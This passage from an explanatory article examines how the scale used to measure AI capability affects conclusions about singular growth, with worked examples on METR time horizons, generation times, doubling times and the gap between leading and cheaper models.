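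| dA/dt = A | exponential | a straight line | no, on either scale |
| dA/dt = A × ln A | super-exponential | exponential | no, on either scale |
| dA/dt = A² | super-exponential | super-exponential | yes, on the same date |

The middle row shows that a change of scale can change the conclusion about whether capability's growth rate is rising. Someone who measures A finds that progress is faster than any exponential, while someone who measures the logarithm of A finds exponential growth. They must still agree about whether and when capability becomes infinite.

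### When only the measure becomes infinite

Some natural measures aren't similar, and then one can become infinite while nothing remarkable happens on the other. Ord's example is *mean time between failures*, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose a system does one task an hour, and its failure rate falls in a straight line from 10% to zero over ten years.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
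|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column goes to infinity on a definite date, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contains an infinity at the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and disappears in better ones, while the infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

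METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like mean time between failures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which a long task is a chain of steps that the system must all get right. If each step fails with probability ε, the system has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps. A failure rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 0.1% gives 693, and zero gives an infinite horizon.

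An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, however long the task. Ord argues that such a system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and that another system could still be better at the same kinds of work by solving harder problems or using much less computing. He similarly argues about efficiency that, even with unlimited computing, current methods might do poorly where no one has a clear way to grade the answers.

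### How long each generation takes

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next. Ord therefore separates how much capability each cycle adds from how long the cycle takes, which he calls the *generation time*.

If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot be singular, however large the steps are, because only finitely many generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, under the rule f(A) = A², continuous improvement made the score infinite within a year. If each system instead adds the square of its own score once a year, starting from 1, the scores over the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The score grows far faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. The same holds if generations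 get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a day.

If generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough, however, even small gains can produce a singularity. Suppose the first generation takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and each adds one point. Infinitely many generations then fit into one year, and the score becomes infinite at the end of it. By Ord's theorem, capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total has no limit, so no gain per generation, however large, produces a singularity.

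Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the length of a generation matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled in roughly 1,200 generations. This took two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

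Doubling time, the more familiar measure, mixes the two quantities:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(new score / old score).

A loop that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. Suppose a company releases one model a year and the scores run 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. The score will always be finite because each model still takes a year, but someone who saw only the doubling times might expect them to reach zero and the score to become infinite.

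Doubling time also depends on the scale used to measure capability, since doubling a score doesn't double its logarithm. Generation time is the same number of months on any scale. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, already take only seconds, but they change such a small part of the system that their gains should soon run out. Retraining a model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. If generation times fell to some minimum and each generation still multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would speed up and then settle into a faster exponential, until capability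 approached whatever ceiling it has.

Progress can be dangerously fast without being singular. Ord's example is AI that makes progress ten times as fast as human researchers would have, so that a decade of advances arrives each year. This claim is about when advances arrive, so it holds on every scale.

### Finite data and finite gaps

Whether capability would ever become infinite depends on f at every level, including levels that no system has reached. Suppose improvement follows f(A) = A² up to a score of 1,000 and f(A) = 1,000 × A above it. A curve fitted to data below 1,000 will have an elasticity of 2 and predict infinite capability on a definite date, but growth above 1,000 is only exponential. A process with an elasticity below 1 today could also turn singular later. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence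 against, and recommends also watching how the elasticity changes and how far generation times could fall. The measurements are also noisy, so they may not show whether an elasticity close to 1 is above or below it.

METR's data have been consistent with more than one long-run curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models time horizons as the product of two technologies, the base model and its training to reason, each of which improves quickly at first and then levels off. The resulting curve resembled METR's results up to early 2026, but it predicts that exponential growth will end unless new breakthroughs keep arriving. By November, time horizons were growing even faster. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't settle the long-run trend, because the model allows for further breakthroughs.

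Even if someone established the long-run curve, it wouldn't show which of two actual gaps is larger. Ord's result about similar measures concerns only their behavior at infinity, so switching from a score to its logarithm can still change which of two steps between existing models was larger.

Fogelson and colleagues show how this affects the gap between the leading models and cheaper ones that developers train on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the leading companies also increase their spending exponentially. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap eventually shrinks towards zero because both models approach the limit. On many measures without an upper limit, such as the time horizon, the gap can last forever. Suppose the leading model's time horizon doubles every six months, the cheaper model's doubles every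 year, and METR's success curve has a slope of 1.

| Measure | Leading model now | Cheaper model now | Gap now | Leading model in two years | Cheaper model in two years | Gap in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 8 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 128 hours | 8 hours | 120 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 99.9% | 95% | 5 points |
| Date of reaching the cheaper model's level | a year ago | now | 1 year | now | in two years | 2 years |

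For the same models, the gap grows twentyfold when measured in hours but shrinks by more than three-quarters when measured by success on one-hour tasks. In the last row, the cheaper model falls from one year behind to two, and no rescaling can change this lag because it is based on dates.

The lag in years measures timing, but someone choosing between the models may need a different measure. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. For that engineer, the gap between the models is closing, because both will soon get nearly everything right. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, and for that engineer the gap keeps growing.
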